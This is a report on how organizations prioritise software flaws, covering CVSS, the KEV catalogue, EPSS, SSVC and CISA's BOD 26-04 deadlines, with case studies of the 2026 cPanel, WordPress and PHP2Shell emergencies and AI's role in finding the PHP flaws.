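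A flaw's basic severity score is the same on every machine and does not change when attacks begin. In an example from ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), a newsletter for companies that run other firms' computers, a flaw rated 9.8 on an internal service can wait until one rated 7.5 on an internet-facing gateway is fixed. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, likewise recommends considering evidence of attacks, exposure and the system's importance to the business.

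High scores are also too common to help much. In October 2023 FIRST examined 139,473 flaws and found that 80,024 of them, or 57%, scored 7 or higher. This group contained 82% of the flaws that attackers used over the next 30 days, so the scores are somewhat informative. But attackers used only 4% of the group, and a team that can fix a tenth of its flaws still has to choose among the more than half that score 7 or higher.

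Some flaws have no score when a team needs one. Many organizations take their scores from a database run by NIST, the US standards institute. Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* warns that most new flaws will arrive without NIST's assessment. Tenable has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells an alternative, but a team that sorts by score still needs a rule for flaws without one.

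### A list, a forecast and a decision tree

The KEV catalogue is the simplest alternative. Under *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 order that created the catalogue, CISA adds a flaw when there is reliable evidence that attackers are using it against real organizations, and when it has a CVE number and a clear remedy, such as a patch. A team compares the list with its inventory and fixes whatever matches. The evidence is strong, but CISA can't list a flaw until attackers have used it against someone.

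The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) tries to forecast attacks. FIRST updates it every day:

1. It collects facts about each published flaw, such as the vendor, the type of mistake, the flaw's age and whether anyone has published exploit code.
2. A machine-learning model, trained on records of past attacks, looks for the combinations of facts that tended to go with exploitation.
3. The model gives each flaw a probability, from 0 to 1, that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days.
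4. Each organization picks a threshold that suits its capacity and fixes the flaws above it.

In FIRST's test on the same 139,473 flaws, an EPSS threshold of 10% selected 3,735, including 63% of the flaws that attackers used in the following month. The team would miss more of the dangerous flaws than with a CVSS threshold of 7, but would have less than a twentieth of the work. FIRST runs EPSS, so it was testing its own product. Attackers also use many old flaws month after month, and continued use is easier to forecast than a first attack.

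Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces an instruction instead of a number. In the version described by Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, staff answer four questions in turn:

- Has anyone exploited the flaw, or published a demonstration of how to do it?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?
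- How important is the system to the organization's mission and to people's well-being?

Each combination of answers leads to one of a few actions, from "track", which leaves the flaw for routine maintenance, to "act", which requires an urgent response. A manager can see why a flaw got its priority, which is harder with an EPSS score of 0.07. But someone has to judge in advance which action each combination should lead to. SSVC can also use the other methods, for example by taking the answer about exploitation from the KEV catalogue.

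### What a better rule gains

Suppose an organization has 10,000 unfixed flaws, attackers will use 140 of them, and the staff can fix 1,000 before the attacks begin. If the staff pick at random, they fix about 14 of the dangerous flaws. If they pick at random among flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more, and FIRST's proportions apply, they fix about 20. If they follow a rule that puts 60% of the dangerous flaws into the first 1,000, they fix 84.

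| How the team chooses 1,000 flaws | Dangerous flaws fixed | Dangerous flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14 | 126 |
| At random among CVSS scores of 7 or more | 20 | 120 |
| With a rule that finds 60% of the dangerous ones | 84 | 56 |

If the team picked at random, it would have to fix 6,000 flaws to catch 84, which would take six months at the typical rate. No realistic sprint would add that much capacity, so choosing flaws better would help more here than working faster.

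Even with the better rule, 916 of the 1,000 repairs go to flaws that nobody would have attacked, and 56 dangerous ones remain unrepaired. One of those could be enough for a serious break-in. Like the backlog model, the example does not account for how much harm each flaw could do.

### If AI changes which flaws attackers use

KEV and EPSS both depend on past attacks. KEV lists the flaws that attackers have already used, and EPSS is used to find flaws that resemble them. According to Security Arsenal, CISA has acknowledged that its review of intrusions describes conditions before AI was finding flaws on a large scale.

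Suppose AI lets attackers use kinds of flaw that used to be too much trouble. Let n be the share of the 140 dangerous flaws that belong to these unfamiliar kinds. If the rule still finds 60% of the familiar ones but does no better than chance (10%) on the rest, then:

dangerous flaws fixed = 140 × [60% × (1 − n) + 10% × n]

| Unfamiliar share of dangerous flaws (n) | Fixed with the rule | Fixed at random |
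|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84 | 14 |
| 25% | 67 | 14 |
| 50% | 49 | 14 |
| 75% | 32 | 14 |
| 100% | 14 | 14 |

Even when half of the dangerous flaws are unfamiliar, the rule still catches more than three times as many as random choice. But the table may overstate its benefit, because a team that spends its whole month on familiar flaws might fix none of the others. In that case, random choice would do better if more than five sixths of the dangerous flaws were unfamiliar. A team could guard against this by reserving part of its capacity for exposed systems whose flaws have no history of attacks.

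So far there is no clear sign of such a change. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) examined 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be half that or well above it. The sample also includes only flaws whose finders said they had used AI, and attackers do not publish their methods.

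Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is changing the types of flaws people discover, but this is not yet evidence that attackers prefer different ones. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, told Greig that attackers may find it easier to use AI on published patches and announcements than to look for zero-days. If so, ranking published flaws would still be useful, but teams would have less time to act on the ranking.

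In about 23% of VulnCheck's cases, attacks had begun by the day of disclosure. At that rate, attackers would be using about 33 of the 140 dangerous flaws before the team could start ranking them. Faster patching would help limit the damage, but the team would also have to look for intruders.

### Whether the KEV deadlines sped up repairs

The 2021 directive gave agencies two weeks to fix most flaws on the KEV list. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies had fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Bitsight, a company that scans organizations from the outside, reported in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that the median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was listed and 621 days if it was not.

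Neither comparison isolates the effect of the deadline. CISA lists flaws that have a clear remedy and that attackers are already using, and many are in well-known products and have been in the news. Administrators would probably have fixed such flaws sooner than others even without a list. The directive did not bind most of the organizations Bitsight scanned, so the deadline cannot explain their speed, although they may have treated the list as advice.

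Comparing how agencies and other organizations handle the same listed flaws is more informative. Bitsight found that federal agencies met the deadlines more often. But agencies also received regular scans from CISA and had to report their progress, and either could have produced the difference without a deadline. SecurityWeek notes that the directive did not penalize agencies that were late. Together, the list, scans, reports and deadlines very likely sped up repairs, but the evidence doesn't show how much the deadlines contributed.

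Outside government, patching has become slower and less complete. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organizations had fully fixed 26% of KEV-listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to do so rose to 43 days. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring of CISA used these figures to argue for a new approach. "Fully fixed" is a strict standard, because a flaw doesn't count as fixed if even one machine is missed. Even so, a list of urgent flaws is of limited use if about three quarters of them remain open somewhere in the organization.

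### From 30 days to three

Federal deadlines had been getting shorter for a decade:

| Order | Flaws it covered | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan after the 2015 sprint | Critical flaws | 30 days |
| BOD 19-02 (2019) | Critical flaws on systems that face the internet | 15 days |
| BOD 22-01 (2021) | Flaws in the KEV catalogue | Two weeks, or six months for flaws numbered before 2021 |
| BOD 26-04 (2026) | All recorded flaws | From three days to the next major upgrade |

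A binding operational directive (BOD) is an order that federal civilian agencies must follow. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaces both earlier directives. It does not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. CISA can still issue a separate order for a single emergency, as it did for the web programming language PHP in October 2026.

CISA's main reason was that attackers' use of AI might further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The agency also wanted other agencies to stop treating every flaw as equally urgent. The 2021 directive gave them the same two weeks to fix a listed flaw whether it was on an isolated machine or a public server, and it did not say which other flaws they could safely postpone.

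### The four questions and the time limits

Under the new directive, an agency needs four answers for each flaw on each machine. CVSS plays no part, as Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, points out. The questions are a variant of SSVC, and CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* defines them:

- **Exposed:** can strangers reach the machine over the internet or another public network?
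- **Listed:** is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- **Automatable:** can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to breaking in?
- **Impact:** does the attacker gain total control of the software (or all the information on the system), or only part of it?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions, which concern the flaw itself. Each agency must determine which of its own machines are exposed. According to Automox, a company that sells patching software, an agency that does not know whether a machine is exposed must assume that it is. An agency with a poor inventory therefore faces more short deadlines.

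The sixteen combinations lead to these limits:

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not listed, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Listed, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
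| Listed, exposed | 14 days | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system. "Check" means forensic triage, in which staff look for signs that an intruder has already broken in. The check makes sense for these flaws because attackers are known to be using them and could have taken full control before the patch was installed.

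The time limit depends on which of the four conditions a flaw meets, as well as how many. CyberScoop wrote that it depends on the number, which is roughly right for the worst cases because any three conditions lead to a three-day limit. But among flaws that meet only one condition, a listed flaw must be fixed in 14 days, while one that gives total control can wait for the next upgrade. Evidence of real attacks therefore counts for more than potential damage, which is nearly the reverse of sorting by severity.

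The limits are in calendar days, so a flaw listed on a Friday may be due on Monday. ENKVA explains that the count starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a machine, whichever happens first.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* also sets out the timetable that CISA's guidance suggests for the forensic check. Within two hours of the listing, staff decide whether the flaw needs a check. Over the rest of the first day they save evidence, then apply the patch and start to contain any intrusion. They analyse the evidence on the second day and write a report on the third. Saving the evidence first matters because a restart can erase data in a computer's memory, including traces of an intruder.

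### Alternatives to a patch

Agencies can sometimes gain time by changing one of the answers. For example, if a listed flaw gives total control but is not automatable, the limit is three days on an exposed machine. If staff take the machine off the internet, the limit becomes 14 days, which leaves more time to test the patch.

This does not work for every flaw. Automox says that a listed, automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control gets a longer limit on a machine that is not exposed, but CERT/CC's table gives it three days and a forensic check whether or not the machine is exposed. An intruder who got in through another machine could still use such a flaw to spread quickly.

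The rules for cloud companies that serve the government allow mitigation more explicitly. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies these companies, does not require a full repair within the limit if the provider has reduced the danger so that the flaw is no longer automatable or no longer reachable from the internet. It also tells providers to assume that every flaw is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't.

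Agencies normally fix a flaw by installing the vendor's patch. An agency that would have severe difficulty doing so is supposed to contact CISA, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). If there is no patch, the agency can switch off the affected feature or disconnect the system. Either could be better than leaving a dangerous flaw open, but people would lose a feature or system they depend on.

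### Two flaws from June 2026

Ivanti Sentry is a gateway between mobile phones and a company's internal systems. It had a flaw that let a stranger run commands with full control of the machine, and exploit code was public. Its CVSS score was 10.0. On an exposed gateway the answers are:

- exposed: yes
- listed: yes
- automatable: yes
- impact: total

The limit is three days with a forensic check. CISA listed the flaw on 11 June and set a due date of 14 June.

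A flaw in Cisco's Catalyst SD-WAN Manager, which controls an organization's network links, let a logged-in attacker create or overwrite files. Its severity score was 6.5. If CISA judged that exploiting the flaw could not be automated and gave only partial control, the limit is 14 days whether or not the machine is exposed. CISA listed the flaw on 15 June with a due date of 29 June, which is consistent with that limit.

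Severity scores would have put these two flaws in the same order as the new table does. The bigger difference from older methods is in how the table treats flaws that CISA has not yet listed. Under the 2021 directive, neither flaw would have had a KEV deadline until CISA listed it. Under the new table, an agency would have had three days to fix the unlisted Ivanti flaw on an exposed gateway, and 60 days to fix the unlisted Cisco flaw on an exposed machine. On an internal machine, the Cisco flaw could have waited for the next upgrade.

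That makes the directive depend less on past attacks than the KEV catalogue alone does. If AI leads attackers to unfamiliar flaws, the questions about exposure, automation and control can still identify many of the dangerous ones. But the answers may change. A flaw that only a skilled person could exploit in June might be automatable by December, and CISA would have to notice and correct its published answer.

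### Whether agencies can keep to the limits

The directive has three phases. Agencies had to start updating their policies immediately, change their procedures within 60 days (by 7 August 2026, according to FedRAMP) and begin meeting the new limits within 180 days, by 7 December. The first real compliance figures can't come until after that date. FedRAMP brought forward its own rules for cloud companies by about six months to match, and it will revoke the certification of any company that still doesn't follow them after 7 March 2027.

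CISA tested the limits against the records of one large agency. Butera told reporters that only 1% of the flaws there fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. CISA expects that deferring the second group will free enough time to fix the first group faster.

Agencies will probably struggle with the longer deadlines as well as the three-day limit. If an agency has 10,000 open flaws in those proportions, about 100 are due in three days, 3,900 are due in 14 or 60 days, and 6,000 can wait. The agency must therefore fix 4,000 flaws within 60 days, whereas a typical organization in the Cyentia and Kenna research would fix about 2,000. Federal agencies may be faster, and the first wave is the hardest because it includes the old backlog.

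Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Tenable adds that most exploited flaws give attackers total control, so agencies should treat forensic checks as routine. Both views are consistent with Butera's 1%, which is a share of all flaws, including the great majority that nobody exploits. In an agency with a million open flaws across its machines, 1% would be 10,000 urgent repairs.

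Wiley Rein's lawyers call the limits "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic", and warn that people could mistake them for a patching schedule for every organization. They also object that CISA gives no guidance on flaws that attackers exploit before CISA adds them to the KEV list. The table covers the worst of these, because it sets a three-day limit for an unlisted flaw that is exposed, can be exploited automatically and gives attackers total control. The lawyers also complain about flaws with no patch, and that objection is harder to answer.

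Patching quickly also brings back the risk of installing a faulty patch, though three days is enough for a short test that reduces this risk. Large organizations' own procedures may be a greater obstacle. Carpenter points out that many need a committee to approve each change, and that few scanning tools could apply the four questions when CISA published them. CISA also had not answered the questions about automation and control for every flaw.

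Another weakness is that agencies judge each flaw separately. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* describes two flaws, one in an exposed web server and one in the Windows login system on an internal network. Neither was on the KEV list, and each could wait if judged alone, but an attacker could use them together to get from the internet to the computer that controls everyone's accounts. Securin sells its own ranking as a supplement, but the problem is real and applies to any method that ranks flaws one at a time.

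The table also omits the importance of the system, which is a factor in SSVC. Two equally exposed machines with the same flaw get the same limit, even if one pays pensions and the other stores old newsletters. Year 2000 managers began by identifying the services that could not be allowed to fail. An agency can still do this and repair its most important systems first, because the limits are maximums.

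The 60% of flaws that can wait still need some attention. A major upgrade may be years away, and old systems sometimes never get one. Staff have to record each postponed flaw and recheck it whenever CISA updates its lists or someone connects another machine to the internet, because either change may suddenly put the flaw under the three-day limit.

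## Three web emergencies of 2026: cPanel, WordPress and PHP

Researchers reported serious flaws in cPanel in April 2026, WordPress in July and PHP in October. Together, the three run a large part of the web. In each case, the flaws allowed remote code execution, or something close to it, without a password. More than 98% of cPanel servers had the patch within days, yet attackers did far more visible damage to them than they did in October, when hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution against the PHP flaws.

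### cPanel: attacks two months before the patch

Hosting companies install cPanel on their servers so that customers can manage their websites, email and databases. A companion program, WHM, gives the company control of the whole server, which may hold hundreds of customers' sites. Two parts of the software recorded who had logged in, and cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026) explains that only one of them cleaned the incoming data first. A stranger could use the other part to make the server treat them as a logged-in administrator.

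Attackers knew about the flaw long before cPanel did. The head of the hosting company KnownHost confirmed that the company had seen attempts to exploit it from 23 February, 64 days before the patch (Webhosting.today, 2026).

cPanel received two reports of a possible problem in April. It could not reproduce the fault from the first, and an industry source told Webhosting.today that cPanel had replied that nothing was wrong. The second report had more detail, and engineers confirmed the flaw the same day, 27 April. cPanel puts the time from confirmation to patch at about 28 hours, although its own timeline runs from 10:47 one morning to 16:19 the next afternoon, or 29 and a half. That is fast for a program with many supported versions. But the count leaves out the time cPanel spent with a report it could not reproduce, about two weeks if the industry source is right.

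Customers got about four hours' warning, because cPanel published a support article before the updates were ready. Several hosting companies took the control panel offline that day. This precaution caused fairly little disruption, since visitors can usually still reach a website while its owner can't use the control panel.

Attacks grew quickly once the flaw was public. Of the roughly 1.05 million cPanel servers visible to Censys, a company that scans the internet, 146 were taking part in attacks on 30 April and 15,448 on 1 May. The Shadowserver Foundation, which also monitors attacks, saw more than 44,000 cPanel-related addresses scanning or attacking its decoy servers on 30 April, according to Help Net Security's *Multiple threat actors actively exploit cPanel vulnerability (CVE-2026-41940)*. A hosting server that attacks other machines has probably been taken over, but neither organisation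 counted break-ins directly, and their figures for 30 April differ too much to rely on either.

The firmest evidence of harm comes from ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Censys found 7,135 cPanel servers, about 0.7% of those it could see, with files renamed the way one ransomware program renames them. The true number was higher, because Censys could find the renamed files only on servers that displayed their file lists publicly. Some attackers also reportedly wiped victims' backups. Others used the servers to attack more machines, and one group used the flaw to spy on governments and armed forces in South-East Asia.

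cPanel reached 98% coverage with automated tools that installed the update without waiting for each administrator. It also wrote patches for several versions it no longer supported. Some hosts had locked their servers to a particular version, which blocked the update, and cPanel's engineers had to work through those cases with them. The 98% is cPanel's own figure, and if it applies to the servers Censys counted, about 21,000 were still unpatched.

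### Why the patch did not remove intruders

The patch stopped outsiders from getting past the login, but an intruder who was already inside no longer needed the flaw. They could have created an administrator account, copied passwords, added their own login key or scheduled a program to let them back in, and all of these keep working after the update. A patched server therefore counts towards the 98% even if an intruder still has access to it.

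Finding such an intruder is much harder than installing a patch. cPanel released a script that searched for traces of the attack, but the first version raised many false alarms and administrators had to run a corrected one. Some intruders also switched off the server's security logs, so a clean result did not prove that nobody had broken in.

Webhosting.today and Help Net Security therefore pass on the advice to rebuild a compromised server from a clean backup instead of trying to clean it up. That backup has to be older than the break-in. If an intruder got in on 23 February, a host that kept 30 days of backups would have had no clean copy left by 28 April.

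One customer reported that attackers took over a new cPanel server on 29 April, before the customer had put anything on it. The patch had been out for about a day, so the hosting company may have set up the server from an old copy of the software, much as companies reintroduced Log4Shell by using old templates.

### WordPress: forced updates on a Friday

WordPress is free software for building and running websites. On Friday 17 July its security team released patches for two flaws that an attacker could combine to create an administrator account and then run code on the server. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, had found the combination, known as wp2shell, and reported it privately. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) rates it among the most significant security events in WordPress's recent history.

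WordPress turned on forced automatic updates for the affected versions, so that sites would install the patch without their owners having to act. Only versions 6.9 and 7.0 had both flaws. Version 6.8 had one, and older versions had neither, so sites that had not been updated for years, which are usually the ones at risk, were not exposed to these flaws.

Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, saw the first probing at 23:29 UTC that evening and the first clear attempt to use one of the flaws 13 minutes later. Over the weekend, other researchers worked out the attack from the patch and began circulating working code. Kues held back the technical details until Monday 20 July, but by then anyone determined enough could already find them. The forced updates mattered so much because site owners had at most a day or two, over a weekend, to patch their sites.

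Wordfence's paying customers got a firewall rule against the attack on the day of the patch. Users of its free version had to wait until 16 August because of the company's standard 30-day delay. The attack began within hours, so a rule that arrived a month later was of little use except to sites where the update had failed.

Wordfence told site owners to check that the update had installed and to look for administrator accounts they did not recognize. It doesn't report how many sites updated or how many attackers broke into, so its account shows that the attacks were fast but not how much harm they did. It also doesn't describe any sites shutting down as a precaution.

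### How AI helped find the PHP flaws

PHP is the programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, including WordPress sites. The October emergency, known as PHP2Shell, involved two flaws in PHP itself, so a site could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes.

AI clearly helped to find at least one of the two PHP flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that researchers at the security company Calif found it with the GPT-5.6 Sol model, and that another company, Wiz, independently found both. This account benefits OpenAI, because the discovery came through its programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. But *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, gave the same account.

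AI seems to have mattered most in showing that the PHP fault was dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers working with AI took two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug, which had stumped human developers, into working exploits. Wiz described the steps needed as exceptionally complex (quoted in Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*). Neither cPanel nor Wordfence credits AI with discovering the cPanel or WordPress flaws.

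Calif found the PHP flaw in August, and the companies involved spent about two months preparing. PHP's volunteers wrote the patches while Cloudflare and others built traffic filters, which block requests that look like an attack before they reach the website. Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, helped plan the release. This was far more preparation than OpenSSL's users had before Heartbleed, but involving more people also increased the risk of a leak.

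### The leak and the first day

The flaws stayed secret until Tuesday 20 October, when someone leaked technical details and sample attack code, according to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). That evening PHP's maintainers announced that two critical flaws existed and told users to prepare for patches, which came out at 14:00 UTC on Wednesday.

CrowdSec, which sells traffic filters, and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), based on decoy servers, cover those hours in detail. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) adds the earliest date.

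| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | First attempts, as Amazon later reports |
| 20 October | Details leak, and PHP announces that patches are coming |
| 20 October, 21:57 | A request that looks like an attack reaches one of OffSeq's decoys |
| 21 October, 10:13 | CrowdSec releases a filter rule based on the leaked details |
| 21 October, 10:37 | The rule blocks its first request |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

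If Amazon is right about 17 October, someone outside the group knew about the flaws three days before the leak. But an early request can resemble an attack by coincidence, so the later dates are more certain.

Constantin (2026) reports, in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, the counts that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, published for the company's whole network. There were thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by early Thursday.

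Website owners had to decide what to do before a patch was available. Officials in countries including the United States and Japan advised companies to install the patch as soon as it came out or consider taking their sites down. Greig (2026) reports in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that several governments and Nintendo took some of their websites offline in advance. Japanese banks and airlines suspended services, and Wikipedia switched off some of its services until staff had patched them.

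### What officials knew on 21 October

They knew that the flaws were critical, the details were public and attacks had begun. Joviane Jardim of the security company Detectify told Greig that attackers were listing every server that reported running PHP, sorted by version, so that they could attack once they had compared the patch with the old code. Greig adds that with AI, most attackers could build a working exploit in under an hour.

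Nobody had seen an attack succeed, however. The security company watchTowr said that attackers were trying various tools written with the help of AI and that none had worked so far, but it expected some to work soon. CISA and the PHP Foundation had not seen a successful attack either.

The official advice was therefore based on a forecast that attackers would have an exploit within the hour. Thomas Caspers, the BSI's vice-president, said on Thursday that the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit" and that his agency had planned for faster attackers. The forecast was wrong for most attackers but closer for skilled ones. A researcher at the security startup Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day.

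### What emerged afterwards

The millions of attempts were mostly harmless. In CrowdSec's data for the first five days, half of the 1,187 addresses that tried the attack sent a single request. The known techniques need several requests to the same server, and only 24 addresses sent ten or more to one sensor. On Thursday a group of machines that had mostly been attacking a different flaw switched to PHP for about five hours. CrowdSec quotes another company, Sansec, which tested the public attack code and found that it failed against PHP's default settings.

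AI may have added to the number of bad attack tools. VulnCheck counted hundreds of attack programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and very few were genuine. That would fit watchTowr's description of tools written with AI, but nobody has shown that AI produced most of them, or that attackers used AI in the attacks that eventually worked.

The first report of a serious victim came on 23 October, when Unit 42, the research division of Palo Alto Networks, linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws. Unit 42 withdrew the report two days later because it could not confirm how the intruder had got in (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

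Researchers used decoy servers to confirm that the attack could work. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, recorded attackers running commands on his unpatched decoys over the weekend of 24 and 25 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports 35 successes and notes that Karimi had chosen settings that made the attack easier. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports two successful attacks on the company's own vulnerable decoys on 28 October, both from the same address.

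CISA added both flaws to the KEV catalogue on Monday 26 October and gave federal agencies until Thursday to deal with them, the same three days that Directive 26-04 sets for the most dangerous flaws. At that point no organization had publicly confirmed a break-in. The order came five days after the patch, so it did little for agencies that had acted on the first warnings, but it set a deadline for the others.

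The danger has not passed. The security company Trail of Bits has an exploit that, according to its chief executive, works against ordinary servers under normal load. It has kept the exploit private, but others could build one. Researchers have also found related flaws, as they did in the weeks after Log4Shell. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that one flaw, which became public in late October, did not get an emergency patch. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another that reopened the same route into a server.

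### How many PHP servers have the patch

PHP's maintainers patched only versions 8.2 and newer. Jardim estimated that about half of all PHP websites run older versions, so their owners could not simply install the official update. Some can get a patched copy of versions 7.4 to 8.1 from another source, and the rest have to move to a newer version, which may break their site. Jardim thought many of these sites had nobody watching them.

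Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* tracks repairs hourly, using the version numbers that servers report. These are only a rough guide, because some servers hide their version, and one with a repaired copy of an old release may still report the old number and look vulnerable. A server can also look repaired but still be vulnerable. CrowdSec warns that administrators have to restart PHP after updating it, because programs that are already running continue to use the faulty code.

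PHP is also built into other products. By 26 October Cisco had confirmed that four of its product lines were affected and was still investigating others, while Oracle was adding to its list of affected products. As with Log4j, customers had to wait for the vendors to tell them whether they were affected.

### Whether going offline was prudent

Going offline makes sense if:

chance of a break-in while online × cost of a break-in > hours offline × cost of each hour

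Suppose a bank loses $20,000 for each hour its website is down and would lose $10 million in a break-in. Going offline for the 16 hours before the patch arrives would cost $320,000, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during those hours is above 3.2%. A small agency that holds sensitive records might lose $100 an hour and $500,000 in a break-in. Its 16-hour shutdown would cost $1,600 and be worthwhile if the chance of a break-in were above 0.32%.

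These numbers are invented, but the cPanel attacks help show what a realistic chance might be. The ransomware visibly hit about 0.7% of servers in the first week. Even if all 44,000 of Shadowserver's addresses were compromised servers, the share would be about 4%. A 3.2% chance in 16 hours would therefore have been high for an ordinary website, though a bank attracts better attackers.

A traffic filter makes going offline much harder to justify. If the filter stops nine attacks in ten, the bank should go offline only if it thinks the chance of a successful attack without the filter is above 32%. Nobody had good grounds for such a high estimate on 21 October. But the bank had to trust that a filter written hours earlier would work against an attack few people had seen.

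Given what was known that day, a short shutdown was prudent for a site that held sensitive data, had no filter and could go offline without much harm. A shutdown is harder to defend for a large bank or airline behind a good filter, especially because much of the harm falls on customers who cannot make a payment or change a flight. Some of those companies may have known about weaknesses in their systems that outsiders did not know about.

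In hindsight, the shutdowns probably prevented few break-ins, if any. After Log4Shell, nobody knew what share of unpatched servers attackers had broken into. For PHP, there is a small sample from decoys, which are unpatched servers that researchers leave online on purpose. The first known break-ins on these servers came days after the patch, not in the hours before it. There were few decoys, and a skilled attacker might avoid them, so a few undetected break-ins could have happened elsewhere.

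A comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. Banks and airlines had gone offline in Japan, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all said on 22 October that they had not seen a successful attack. The comparison is weak because no country switched off more than a small part of its web. Greig put the number of sites that went offline in the hundreds, while millions of other PHP sites stayed up. CrowdSec's filters alone blocked requests to 771 organizations in 73 countries whose servers were online that week, and the company knew of no confirmed break-in anywhere.

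The shutdowns were still defensible. Tolmo's exploit shows that a capable team could have had a working attack within a day. If such a team had published its work on Wednesday morning, taking sites offline would have looked wise. But the same evidence is a reason to keep shutdowns short. Once the owner has installed the patch, restarted PHP and checked for intruders, staying offline gives no further protection against these flaws.

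### The three cases side by side

| | cPanel, April | WordPress, July | PHP, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning before the patch | About 4 hours | None | Less than a day |
| First reported attempts | 64 days before the patch | The evening of the patch | 4 days before the patch |
| Preparation of the patch | About 29 hours from confirmation | Not given by Wordfence | About two months |
| Patch coverage | Over 98% within days | Not given by Wordfence | About half of sites on versions without an official patch |
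| Known harm | At least 7,135 servers with encrypted files | Attempts, with no count of break-ins | Decoys only, as of 28 October |
| Services interrupted | Control panels at several hosts | None described by Wordfence | Hundreds of websites |
| AI's part in discovery | None reported by cPanel | None reported by Wordfence | Helped find at least one of the two flaws |

Patching speed does not explain the difference in harm. cPanel's customers patched faster than PHP's users could have, but attackers had a two-month head start and could easily automate the attack. PHP's users were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit, because many of them could not get a patch.

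### What updates, hosting companies and filters contributed

Automatic updates did the most to get patches installed. The makers of cPanel and WordPress can send an update directly to the machines that need it. PHP's maintainers cannot, because each copy belongs to a website owner, a hosting company or the maker of another product. Alspach quotes Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security, who expected small and medium businesses to suffer most from the PHP flaws because they had no security budget. These businesses also gain the most when someone else installs the patch.

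A forced update carries the same risk as the CrowdStrike file of 2024, which reached every customer at once. Neither cPanel nor Wordfence reports widespread breakage, but a faulty patch sent to that many websites could do a lot of damage within an evening. The case for taking that risk was strong in July, when attacks began within hours, but it would be weaker for a flaw that attackers can't easily reach.

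Hosting companies can protect many customers with one decision. When a host blocked access to cPanel on 28 April, every site on its servers immediately became safer, including those of customers who had never heard of the flaw. Hosts also tested cPanel's detection script on large numbers of real servers and found the errors in it. But putting many customers on one server also helps attackers, since one unpatched server exposed every customer on it. KnownHost's February sighting did not lead to a public warning for two months.

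Filters began protecting some PHP users 3 hours and 47 minutes before the patch came out. CrowdSec built its rule from the leaked details, so the leak helped some defenders as well as attackers. The benefit is hard to measure because most of the 10,073 requests that CrowdSec reports blocking would have failed anyway, and the company sells the filters. A filter can block only an attack that somebody has already described, so a rule aimed at the cPanel flaw could not have existed in February unless somebody had studied the attacks and explained them.

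During those two months, an ordinary firewall setting protected cPanel servers by letting only known addresses reach the control panel. Hosts that used it were much safer from strangers, even if they did not know the flaw existed. Webhosting.today recommends making the setting permanent on every server. Unlike a shutdown, it does not take any website offline.

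## How an organization should divide its effort: the competing advice

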